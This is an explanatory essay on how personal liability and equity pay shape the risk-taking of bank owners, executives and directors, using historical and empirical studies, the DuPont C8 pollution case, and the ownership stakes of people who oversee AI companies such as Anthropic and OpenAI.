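When Lehman Brothers failed, its shareholders lost what they had invested but owed nothing more. Until the 1930s, most American bank shareholders faced double liability. If their bank failed, they could lose their investment and the authorities could also charge them up to the par value of their shares, which was the money originally paid into the bank for them. If owners gamble because their losses are limited, banks with double liability should have been safer.

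### Charging shareholders twice

In the earlier example of a bank that owes $90 billion, the safe plan leaves the owners with $12 billion, while the gamble leaves them with either $30 billion or nothing. If the owners must pay an extra L billion when the bank fails, the gamble gives them an average of

(30 − L) ÷ 2.

The owners do better with the safe plan whenever L is above 6. Paid-in capital made up about half of the equity of an average state-chartered bank in the 1920s. At that ratio, a bank with $12 billion in equity would have $6 billion in paid-in capital, so double liability would set L at 6, just enough to remove the owners' gain from this gamble.

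Senator John Sherman, an architect of the national banking system, said in 1864 that double liability would "prevent the stockholders and directors of a bank from engaging in hazardous operations". The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* reports that fewer than ten states required double liability in 1851. By 1930 the federal government and 34 states did. Colorado had triple liability, and California set no limit on shareholders' liability.

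Shareholders could not easily escape liability by selling their shares. Anyone who sold after the bank got into trouble remained liable, and in some states a seller could still be liable for up to a year after the sale if the buyer became insolvent.

Double liability resembles a requirement to hold more capital, but shareholders pay the extra money only after the bank has failed, so it cannot absorb losses and keep the bank open. If banks with double liability failed less often, the most likely reason is that their owners and managers behaved differently.

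### New England bankers and their wives' property

The closest comparison between individual bankers comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Changes in marriage law during that period reduced personal liability for some managers but not others.

Under the old law, most of what a woman brought to a marriage came under her husband's control, so his creditors could take it. New laws let wives keep their property separate, but they protected only couples who married after the laws passed.

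Suppose a banker with $20,000 married a woman with $30,000, and his bank then failed, leaving him owing $40,000. Under the old law, the couple would have paid the whole debt and kept $10,000, but under the new one they would have lost only his $20,000 and kept her $30,000. Two managers with the same job and the same number of shares could therefore have very different amounts to lose.

Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers had less liability because they married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to recognise losses. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–78. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

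This is unusually good evidence, because legislators were changing family property law, not bank regulation. Age alone would not explain why the effects were strongest where the law protected the most wealth, although recently married managers were probably younger and young bankers may take more risk. Bankers who married into wealthy families may still have differed in other ways.

In the study's theory, even a cautious banker benefits from not being personally liable for the bank's debts, because depositors then bear part of the risk. A banker who loses that protection has a reason to borrow less.

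### Double liability in the Great Depression

Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, studied shareholders' liability on a much larger scale, following about 4,200 state-chartered banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933, before federal deposit insurance existed. They paired six states that had single (ordinary limited) liability, including New Jersey and Missouri, with neighbouring states that had double liability, such as New York and Kentucky.

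The two areas in each pair lay in the same Federal Reserve district and had banks of similar size. National banks, which had double liability everywhere, had also failed at similar rates on both sides of the border, which suggests that the two areas had suffered similar economic shocks.

Just under 29% of the banks with double liability got into one of four kinds of trouble, compared with 37% of those with single liability.

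| Form of trouble | Difference under single liability, in percentage points | Difference relative to the double-liability rate |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure | +3.1 | +20% |
| Takeover by another bank | +5.9 | +69% |
| Raising new capital after losses | +0.7 | +33% |
| Temporary closure | −0.9 | −27% |
| Any of these | +8.4 | +29% |

Takeovers account for most of the difference. They usually were not a sign of success in this period, though they can be. In 84% of the acquisitions with complete records, the banks wrote down their paid-in capital.

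Banks with single liability did worse in all eight pairs. The study covers thousands of banks, but the liability rule varied by state, so it effectively compares 12 states. A difference of 8.4 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time. When Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to adjust for local conditions, the estimate rose to 10 points but became less certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

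The two groups had looked similar in 1928, with about the same levels of borrowing and cash. The banks with single liability may have made riskier loans that their accounts did not reveal, or taken more risk after the first losses. Unpaid loans explained more of the extra closures than heavy withdrawals did, so depositor panic does not seem to have been the main cause.

States had chosen their own liability rules, which raises the selection problem again. But none of the double-liability states in the study had changed its rule since 1893. States with a history of financial instability were also more likely to adopt double liability, which would tend to make it look less effective than it was. Other banking rules were similarly strict on average in the two groups, and adjusting for all of them at once reduced the difference to 6.3 points.

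A risky bank could also have chosen the charter that protected its shareholders. The researchers checked for this by looking only at banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, and the effect was, if anything, larger.

Earlier studies had disagreed. Richard Grossman found that states with single liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during crises. Kris Mitchener found no clear relation in county data for 1929–33. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson found that New York City banks with limited liability had less volatile assets, while Esty found that limited-liability banks had more volatile assets in a sample of 84 banks from three other states. The newer study deserves more weight than the state and county averages because it compares individual banks of similar size in neighbouring areas.

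Bank managers and directors of the period typically owned substantial numbers of shares, and state laws required each director to own some, so double liability exposed the people making decisions as well as distant investors. Together with the New England evidence, this suggests that the limit on owners' losses is a large part of the problem, and that equity is less dangerous when its holders can lose more than they invested.

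### Pensions and other debt-like pay

Most states abandoned double liability after 1933, but banks can still give executives something to lose besides their shares by owing them money. This debt-like pay consists of pensions and deferred pay that the executive stands to lose if the company fails, because in a bankruptcy the executive ranks with the other unsecured creditors. The amount is fixed, so a successful gamble doesn't increase it.

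The chief executive in the earlier example owns 0.34% of a bank that owes $90 billion, and would gain $10.2 million on average from the gamble. If failure also wiped out a pension worth more than $20.4 million, the executive would do better on average with the safe plan. But creditors often recover part of what they are owed. If the pension paid out 89 cents on the dollar, as the bank's other debts do when this gamble fails, it would have to be worth about $184 million to deter the executive from gambling. Debt-like pay is therefore a much stronger restraint when it ranks behind the bank's other debts.

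Researchers compare the mix of an executive's holdings with the way the company funds itself:

k = (executive's debt-like pay ÷ executive's shares and options) ÷ (company's debt ÷ company's shares).

An executive with $3 million in pensions and $6 million in equity has a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.5, counting the pensions as company debt. If the company's debt is worth twice as much as its shares, k, the executive's ratio divided by the company's, is 0.25. When k is 1, the executive owns the same fraction of the debt as of the shares, and gains nothing from a decision that only moves money from lenders to shareholders. Bebchuk and Spamann's proposal to tie pay to bonds as well as shares rests on the same idea.

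US companies first had to disclose the value of these pensions in full at the end of 2006, just before the crisis. Van Bekkum (2016), in *Inside Debt and Bank Risk*, used the disclosures to study 319 US banks whose chief executive or finance chief had debt-like pay. Banks where this pay was larger relative to equity lost less of their market value between July 2007 and March 2009. Their shares were less volatile and had less extreme falls. These banks also had fewer bad property loans, depended less on short-term borrowing and did less business outside traditional banking.

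The banks with little debt-like pay had gained more market value before the crisis, as one would expect if the pay had made the other banks' executives cautious. But cautious, old-fashioned banks may also tend to offer generous pensions, in which case the bank's character would explain both the pay and the smaller losses. Van Bekkum used a statistical method meant to address this problem and reached the same result. This evidence is still weaker than the New England comparison, where an outside law changed what bankers could lose.

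Other studies support the same conclusion. According to *Better Safe than Sorry?*, Bennett and colleagues found that banks whose chief executives had more debt-like pay before the crisis were less likely to default during it. Srivastav and colleagues found that chief executives with less debt-like pay used a larger proportion of their banks' spare cash for dividends and share repurchases. Such payments benefit shareholders at lenders' expense if the bank later fails, because the cash is no longer there to repay its debts.

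Investors in other industries also seem to think this pay helps lenders. Van Bekkum cites a study in which Chenyang Wei and David Yermack linked it to higher bond prices, and to lower share returns when business was good.

A government rescue can undo the incentive, though. If the state protects a bank's creditors, as the United States largely did in 2008, it may also protect the executives' pensions, so an executive who expects a rescue has less reason to fear losing the pension. An executive who can withdraw the money on retiring, before the loans go bad, also has less to fear.

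### Deferred bonuses and clawbacks

Reformers have also tried to make bankers bear losses by delaying bonuses or taking back those already paid (clawbacks). A delayed bonus paid in shares still rewards a successful gamble, as Bebchuk and Spamann objected. A fixed cash sum that is forfeited if the bank fails works more like a pension. For this reason, the 2010 Squam Lake report, by a group of economists, recommended that banks withhold a fixed amount of executives' pay.

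Aldunate and colleagues infer from their results that exposing bankers to larger losses would work today. That is plausible, but double liability applied whenever a bank failed and could not pay its debts, whoever was at fault. A clawback often requires someone to show that the accounts were wrong or that a particular banker misbehaved. Bankers may also take the threat of a clawback less seriously if they think their employer would rather avoid a lawsuit.

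US law does little to impose either device on bankers specifically. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 told six agencies to prohibit pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but did not complete them. Some of the agencies proposed the 2016 version again in 2024, but the Federal Reserve did not join them.

In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a separate rule for executives of listed companies in general. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any performance pay from the previous three years that the correct figures would not have justified. This applies even to executives who did nothing wrong, and the company may not reimburse them. The rule does not cover outside directors, or executives whose bank reports its accounts honestly and then fails because its loans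 were too risky.

Britain has regulated bankers' pay more closely. Rules that took effect in 2015 required banks to be able to recover bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them to staff who take significant risks. In 2023 regulators abolished a cap that had limited bonuses to twice a banker's fixed pay, partly because the cap encouraged banks to raise salaries, which are harder to cut or recover. In October 2025 they shortened the most senior bankers' wait for their full bonuses from eight years to four.

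The shorter wait weakens the incentive. If a strategy has a 10% chance of ruining the bank each year, the chance of avoiding failure is 43% over eight years and 66% over four. A clawback could recover the money later, but only if the banker's conduct gave grounds for it and the banker still had the money.

### Who would accept the liability

A rule that makes overseers pay for losses may discourage the people best able to pay. A possible $1 million charge is a much more serious threat to a director worth $5 million than to one worth $50,000, who could pay only a small part of it. The richer candidate may decline the seat and leave it to someone with little to lose. Martin Van Buren, the New York governor and future president, had a similar worry about banks and warned that double liability might leave them with shareholders of "low character."

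The historical evidence is fairly reassuring. Aldunate and colleagues cite several studies of banks with extended liability that do not support this concern. However, the shareholders in those studies could hope for dividends and a rising share price in return for accepting the liability. An outside director on a fixed fee has much less to gain, so the problem could be worse for boards.

People can also move their wealth out of creditors' reach. The New England laws allowed this by separating a wife's property from her husband's, and a modern director could put a house in a spouse's name or money in a trust. Insurance has a similar effect, since a director whose insurer pays the claim stands to lose little more than one with limited liability.

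Depositors may also watch a bank less closely if they expect to collect from its shareholders after a failure. In the Depression, this effect does not seem to have outweighed the caution that double liability encouraged.

A bank can also be too cautious. If it refuses every doubtful borrower, it may never fail, but it will turn away businesses that would have succeeded. Van Bekkum claims only that debt-like pay can help reduce risk, not that the safer banks were better for society.

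Double liability created political problems that were harder to manage than the incentives. Many shareholders had played no part in running their banks, and they were billed after the Depression had already damaged their finances. They often had to sell property to pay, so creditors waited for the money. Resentment led to a campaign for repeal, and deposit insurance seemed to make double liability unnecessary. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1992 that replacing it with government insurance had been a mistake. Charging only managers and directors would at least spare investors who had no say.

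Even a well-enforced charge only raises the limit on an owner's losses. Suppose the owners of the bank that owes $90 billion must pay up to $6 billion if it fails, and they can choose a new gamble that is equally likely to leave the bank with $122 billion or $50 billion. They would either receive $32 billion or pay $6 billion, for an average gain of $13 billion, which is more than the $12 billion they would get from the safe plan. Yet for everyone combined, the gamble would be worth $16 billion less on average than the safe plan.

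Unlimited liability, as in California, would raise the owners' maximum loss to everything they had. A banker worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, whether the bank's failure costs other people $10 million or $10 billion.

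## Equity pay and harm to customers, workers and the public

When a bank fails, lenders and taxpayers bear most of the losses its owners escape. In other industries, the losses may fall on a patient with a faulty implant or a family whose well is contaminated. Some studies link equity pay to such harm, but what boards should learn from them depends on whether shareholders lost or gained from it.

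Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and would stay there if it finished the safety checks on a new product. If the chief executive skips the checks, there is an 80% chance that nothing goes wrong and the price rises to $55, and a 20% chance that the product injures people and the price falls to $20. The average is $48, so shareholders would want the checks. But an executive with options to buy shares at $50 would gain $4 per option on average by skipping them. An executive paid in shares instead would lose $2 per share on average, and so would have no financial reason to skip them.

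But if most of the injured never receive compensation, the price might fall only to $40. The average would then be $52, and shareholders would also want to skip the checks. Replacing the options with shares would leave customers in just as much danger.

### Stock options and product recalls

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak looked to product recalls for signs of recklessness. Gilroy (2015) reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* that from 2004 to 2011 they followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The companies made food, drinks or medical devices, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, and the study counted only recalls in the two more serious of the FDA's three classes.

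Companies that paid their chief executive a larger share of total pay in options over two years were more likely to have a product recall the following year, and they also had more recalls. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. This is probably a relative increase, which would raise a 20% chance of a recall to 27%.

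The link was weaker for executives who had been in the job longer, and almost absent for founders. The researchers suggest that executives grow more cautious with time, and that founders care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. A simpler explanation for founders is that they often already own so many shares that a new option grant barely changes what they stand to gain or lose.

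The study measured options before the recalls, so the recalls cannot have caused the grants. But boards may grant more options at companies that release new products quickly, and new products probably have defects more often. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of defects, because they depend on a decision to withdraw the product. A company that hides its defects will have fewer recalls than an honest one.

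*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examines recall decisions directly and finds that companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer to recall faulty medical devices. The difference was greatest for the most severe defects. These results are less favorable to plain shares. Founders, who looked safe in the study of options, often own large stakes.

Delay left patients using the devices for longer, and it seems to have hurt shareholders too. Waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the stock market penalty on average, especially for severe defects, according to Gies College of Business (2023). This does not prove that waiting lost shareholders money on average, because a study of recalls leaves out suspected defects that turned out to be harmless or never came to light. Large owners are also hard to fire, so their power may explain the delay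 better than their financial stake does.

### False accounts

Executives can also harm people by concealing bad news. Most research on concealment is about company accounts, where it mainly harms investors who buy shares at an inflated price.

*The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) found that companies were more likely to misreport when the chief executive's options were more sensitive to the share price. It found no significant link between misreporting and the executive's shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payments, salary or bonus. Harris and Bromiley (2005) compared matched companies and found more misrepresentation where options made up a high proportion of the chief executive's pay. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found that chief executives were more likely to manipulate earnings if they owned fewer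 shares and held more options with an exercise price above the market price.

The difference between delta and vega helps explain these results. Both can reward false accounts, but only delta can also deter them, because the share price is likely to fall if they are discovered. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which companies lost an average of 38% of their market value after enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

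They tested this on 2,446 US companies from 1992 to 2009, using the average delta and vega of each company's five highest-paid executives. They measured misreporting in three ways: accounting adjustments that the company's circumstances did not explain, later corrections involving fraud or misrepresentation, and SEC enforcement. When they considered delta alone, executives with higher deltas generally seemed more likely to misreport. Once they included vega, that link disappeared in nearly every test, but the link between vega and misreporting remained.

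The differences were large compared with how rarely companies misreport. About 3% of the yearly observations involved a correction for fraud or misrepresentation, and moving from the lowest tenth of vega to the highest raised the probability of one by about three percentage points. SEC enforcement occurred in 2% of observations, and the same move raised its probability by two points.

Companies whose executives have high vegas may differ in other ways, so Armstrong and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time, and still found the link with vega. They then paired companies that were similar in size, recent share returns and many other respects but whose executives had very different vegas. In the high-vega group, 3% of companies had corrections for fraud or misrepresentation and 2% faced SEC enforcement, compared with 2% and 1% in the lower-vega group.

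The link came from the terms of the option grants rather than from later changes in the share price, so a rising share price probably does not explain it. But boards chose those terms and may have given riskier pay to executives who were already inclined to bend the rules. Options may also encourage honesty in some ways. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Executive Risk-Taking Incentives in Voluntary Disclosure Accuracy*, link higher vega to more accurate profit forecasts by managers, which they treat as a sign that managers are revealing what they know.

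False accounts usually hurt shareholders who still own the company when the truth comes out. This evidence is therefore mostly about recklessness that long-term shareholders would not want. Replacing options with shares should help reduce that recklessness, but it would do much less to prevent harm that makes shareholders richer.

### DuPont and the chemical C8

From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont released C8, also known as PFOA, from a West Virginia plant that used it to make Teflon. By the early 1980s, its scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. When 3M, which supplied the C8, reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes or nostrils, and DuPont moved women out of the unit. In 1984, DuPont secretly tested local tap water and found C8 in it.

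*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) used internal documents released in lawsuits to study what DuPont did next. In May 1984 the heads of its business units met to consider whether to stop using C8, keep using it but build an incinerator to reduce emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but DuPont carried on and more than doubled production.

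The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales compare these costs with the other amounts at stake, all converted to their value in 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984, $ million |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using C8 | About 1,100 |
| Harm to the health of people near the plant | 369 |
| Legal costs DuPont eventually paid | About 100 |
| Building and running the incinerator | 18.8 |

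The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among 70,000 people living near the plant and leaves out environmental damage. The incinerator would have been worth building even if it had prevented only a tenth of that harm.

Shareholders would compare the incinerator's cost with what DuPont expected to pay, not with the harm. Carrying on without it is profitable whenever

A > p × (L + R),

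where A is the cost of the incinerator, p is the chance of detection, L is the legal cost after detection and R is the damage to the company's reputation. If R is zero, A is 18.8 and L is 100, polluting is the better choice for shareholders as long as p is below about 19%.

The legal costs look small because they came so late. DuPont paid roughly $1.1 billion in total, including $670 million in 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, the 2017 payment was worth only about $31 million in 1984.

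They argue that DuPont's managers probably thought the chance of detection was below 19%, because it took several unlikely events to expose the company:

- a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against DuPont
- company emails revealed what managers knew
- West Virginia had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical monitoring
- the victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study

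If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

That calculation probably understates the danger DuPont faced. It includes only one route to exposure, but an employee might also have leaked the documents or a regulator might have tested the water. If damage to DuPont's reputation had cost another $100 million in 1984 terms, the break-even chance would have fallen to about 9%. Polluting was plausibly the best choice for shareholders, but the figures do not prove it.

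The documents also don't show that anyone at DuPont made this calculation. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm people. The memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of exposure, though it left out important findings. But when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure in 1991, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

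DuPont's executives held about 1.5 million options in 1984, and every board member outside the compensation committee benefited from an incentive plan linked to earnings. Shapira and Zingales infer that the board had a strong incentive to maximise shareholder value. However, they have no similar company whose overseers lacked such incentives to compare with DuPont, so the case cannot show that equity changed the decision.

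The DuPont case does show that good monitoring on shareholders' behalf can fail to prevent harm to the public. In the 2017 version of their paper, Shapira and Zingales rule out bad governance as the explanation for the pollution. Requiring executives to hold their shares longer would not have solved the problem either. An executive who had to keep shares for ten years after the 1984 meeting could have sold them before DuPont paid its first fine, in 1997. When the story became public in the early 2000s, the managers responsible had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press.

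### Parent companies' liability and executives' options

The *Bestfoods* ruling reduced parent companies' liability for cleanup costs, which led to more pollution at the affected plants. It provides a broader test of whether companies pollute more when they expect to pay less. Akey and Appel mention one case in which the US government claimed $4.8 billion in cleanup costs from Lyondell Chemical, which went bankrupt, and recovered only a fraction of it.

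The plants polluted more because they made fewer improvements to their production processes that reduce pollution. The number of these improvements fell by at least 15%. Output and employment hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. This is much like DuPont's decision not to build the incinerator, but this evidence comes from thousands of companies and a change in the law that they did not choose.

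Akey and Appel also looked at executives' pay. Pollution rose clearly only at companies whose top executives had an above-median vega in the year before the ruling. Companies with high and low deltas showed no similar difference. This result links options to pollution more directly than the DuPont case does. But within these smaller groups, the plants affected by the ruling differed from the others in several ways, and Akey and Appel advise caution.

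It is hard to tell whether the result reflects recklessness or loyalty to shareholders. Share prices had risen around the court hearing, so shareholders apparently expected to gain from the weaker liability. If executives polluted more only because they shared in that gain, the increase should have been largest among those with higher deltas. Perhaps executives who feared a disaster at their own company were more careful than shareholders wanted, and options made them less cautious. Options would then have benefited shareholders but harmed people living near the plants.

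Among listed parent companies, the increase in pollution was about three times as large at those closer to financial distress. Akey and Appel also cite work by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw in which financial distress affected workers' safety. Both findings fit the idea that owners with little left to lose neglect dangers to other people, but they concern companies' finances rather than overseers' stakes.

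A doctoral dissertation by Kutter offers similarly indirect evidence about workers. Using enforcement actions by more than 50 US federal agencies, Kutter found that individual chief executives affected how often their companies committed labour and environmental offences, and how serious the offences were. Companies with more able chief executives committed more non-financial offences. We would expect this if some offences are profitable and able managers are better at finding profits, but it does not show that equity motivates them.

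### Outside directors

All the estimates of recalls, misreporting and pollution in this section concern executives' holdings. Research on audit committees measures directors' equity, but it deals with accounts and its results conflict. Even at DuPont, the people known to have attended the 1984 meeting were business managers and specialist staff. Many of the company's non-executive directors were former executives. Shapira and Zingales think these directors probably owned shares, but do not estimate the shares' effect.

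The medical device study is more relevant to outside directors than the findings about options, because few boards still pay their members in options. However, a chief executive's large stake also brings power that an ordinary director does not have.

Most directors would gain very little through their shares from a decision that saved the company money but harmed the public. A director with $1.8 million of shares in a company worth $100 billion owns 0.0018% of it. If that company saved $18.8 million by not building an incinerator, the director would gain about $340. Very few people would poison a town's water for $340, so the shares alone are unlikely to explain a director's vote. The director's duty to stockholders, and what managers choose to reveal, may matter much more.

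Shapira and Zingales propose changing directors' legal duty of oversight so that alarming information reaches the board from lower levels of the company. This could help if directors want to prevent harm, or if they would be personally liable for ignoring the information. But a board concerned only with shareholder value could read every document about C8 and still decide against the incinerator.

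## Who holds equity among the overseers of AI companies

DuPont's directors answered to shareholders, who stood to gain when polluting was cheap. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, have changed who chooses their directors and what those directors must consider. But many of the people with power over these companies still own part of them or depend on people who do.

### Anthropic's trustees

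Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this was not enough because the law allows directors to give weight to the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders.

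Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats. The trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an early version in which the number of directors the trustees could elect grew over time. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, though one of those seats requires additional approval.

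The trustees are disinterested overseers, and Anthropic says they hold no equity in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, four of the five places were filled by Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped the university obtain access to Claude.

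Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on reappointment. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. A trustee who displeases the chief executive therefore depends on the other trustees, not on the executives, to keep the position.

The trust can lose its board majority if a seat falls vacant. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted only three directors elected by the trust, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The other three directors were the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and an investor, Yasmin Razavi. If the two groups had disagreed, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

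Equity holders may also be able to overrule the trustees. Anthropic created a separate class of shares for non-founder employees, with votes on limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can override the trust. If so, the trustees' independence is secure only while at least one of those groups supports it.

### Founders who can give away shares and keep control

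The seven co-founders control the general shareholder vote through a company they own together. That company holds one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote and no claim on profits. Those votes are enough to decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

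Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. He points out that founders could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each when it went public. At that price, giving away 80% of the ordinary shares would reduce a founder's financial exposure from about $19.9 billion to about $4 billion.

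| One founder's position | Shares | Value at $83 | Gain or loss from a 1% price change (delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before giving any away | 240 million | $19.9 billion | $199 million |
| After giving away 80% | 48 million | $4.0 billion | $40 million |
| After giving away 98% | 4.8 million | $398 million | $4 million |

Even after fulfilling the pledge, a founder would have a much larger stake than almost any outside director. A pledge changes nothing until the founder hands over the shares. Once a charity owns them, a higher share price gives it more to spend, so a founder who cares about its work may still want the price to rise. A founder can also give shares away and keep their votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

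Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, so the fund also has a lot to gain from the company's commercial success.

Anthropic's largest outside investors, by contrast, hold large stakes but cannot vote on general matters. After the public offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%. Both can still influence Anthropic because they sell it computing capacity. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, as Rijo reports.

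### The directors the trustees elect

Anthropic's trustees elect directors, who can approve or reject what executives propose. Those directors may have a financial interest that the trustees lack. On the cover of its November filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested but does not say the same of the directors. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, does not consider a director dependent on the company just because the director owns shares.

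In October the three directors elected by the trust were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. All three have had long careers in ordinary business, where paying directors in shares is normal.

The size of a director's stake would depend heavily on when they received it. A director given $190,000 in shares, the S&P 500 median for a year, would have about 2,300 shares at the offer price and a delta of $1,900. But Anthropic's older stock options let some holders buy shares for about $1.30. A director with 100,000 of those options would have gained about $8.2 million at the offer price and would have a delta of about $83,000. People with no equity would have elected both directors, but the second would lose far more if a decision lowered the share price.

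Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic, and preferred shareholders elected her before the company went public.

Executives have the largest stakes after the founders. On November 27, eight days after trading began, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, used options to buy 830,000 shares and sold them for about $75 million. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that he still had about 2 million shares and 12.6 million options, with some of the options held indirectly. At $90 a share, these holdings were worth about $1.3 billion.

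Rao therefore sold only about 5% of the total and kept a delta of roughly $13 million. The options are so deep in profit that they carry very little vega. Still, the sale shows that an Anthropic executive could turn a large amount of equity into cash within days of the company's listing.

### OpenAI's foundation and its stake

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

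Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation owns a large part of the company it controls. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes the stake as 26% of the company and most of the Foundation's wealth. A 1% fall in the company's value would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity.

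The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This right works like an option, so the Foundation has a financial reason to favour a small chance of enormous success. Its directors do not receive the money, however.

When the new structure began, every Foundation director but one also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. By contrast, the Danish foundations whose companies did best shared no more than two directors with their companies. According to the Chronicle, nonprofit leaders and watchdogs are most alarmed by OpenAI's governance structure. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition that campaigns to keep OpenAI's charitable assets in public use.

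OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors owned no equity, and Altman received none in the 2025 restructuring. But OpenAI was a private company, so unlike a listed company it did not have to publish each director's holdings. An outside director who owns no OpenAI equity may also own shares in a supplier, customer or investor that gains when OpenAI does well.

### OpenAI's agreements on safety

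OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, and it accepted conditions from both. Delaware's include the following:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow the release.
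- The committee's chair, initially Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend all of the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance shareholders' interests with other people's. In deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, the directors of OpenAI Group could not lawfully count the lost profits against the delay. But none of the conditions Delaware listed forbids directors from owning shares. A director with shares would have a duty to ignore a loss they would personally bear, a conflict that rules for judges and auditors are meant to prevent.

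Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, seven weeks before the one-year deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that people lose control of AI with catastrophic results. He does not think OpenAI or the industry in general is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He seems unlikely to approve a release just to please the executives, whatever his financial position.

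### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are ordinary listed companies whose boards oversee their AI work. Both pay outside directors partly in restricted stock. Shareholders formally elect the directors, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half at Alphabet. Both companies have large advertising businesses, so a setback in AI alone should affect their directors' shares less than it would affect Anthropic shares. Alphabet's directors also gain a little when Anthropic does well, because Google owns part of it.

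| Who | Power over the company | Equity stake |
|---|---|---|
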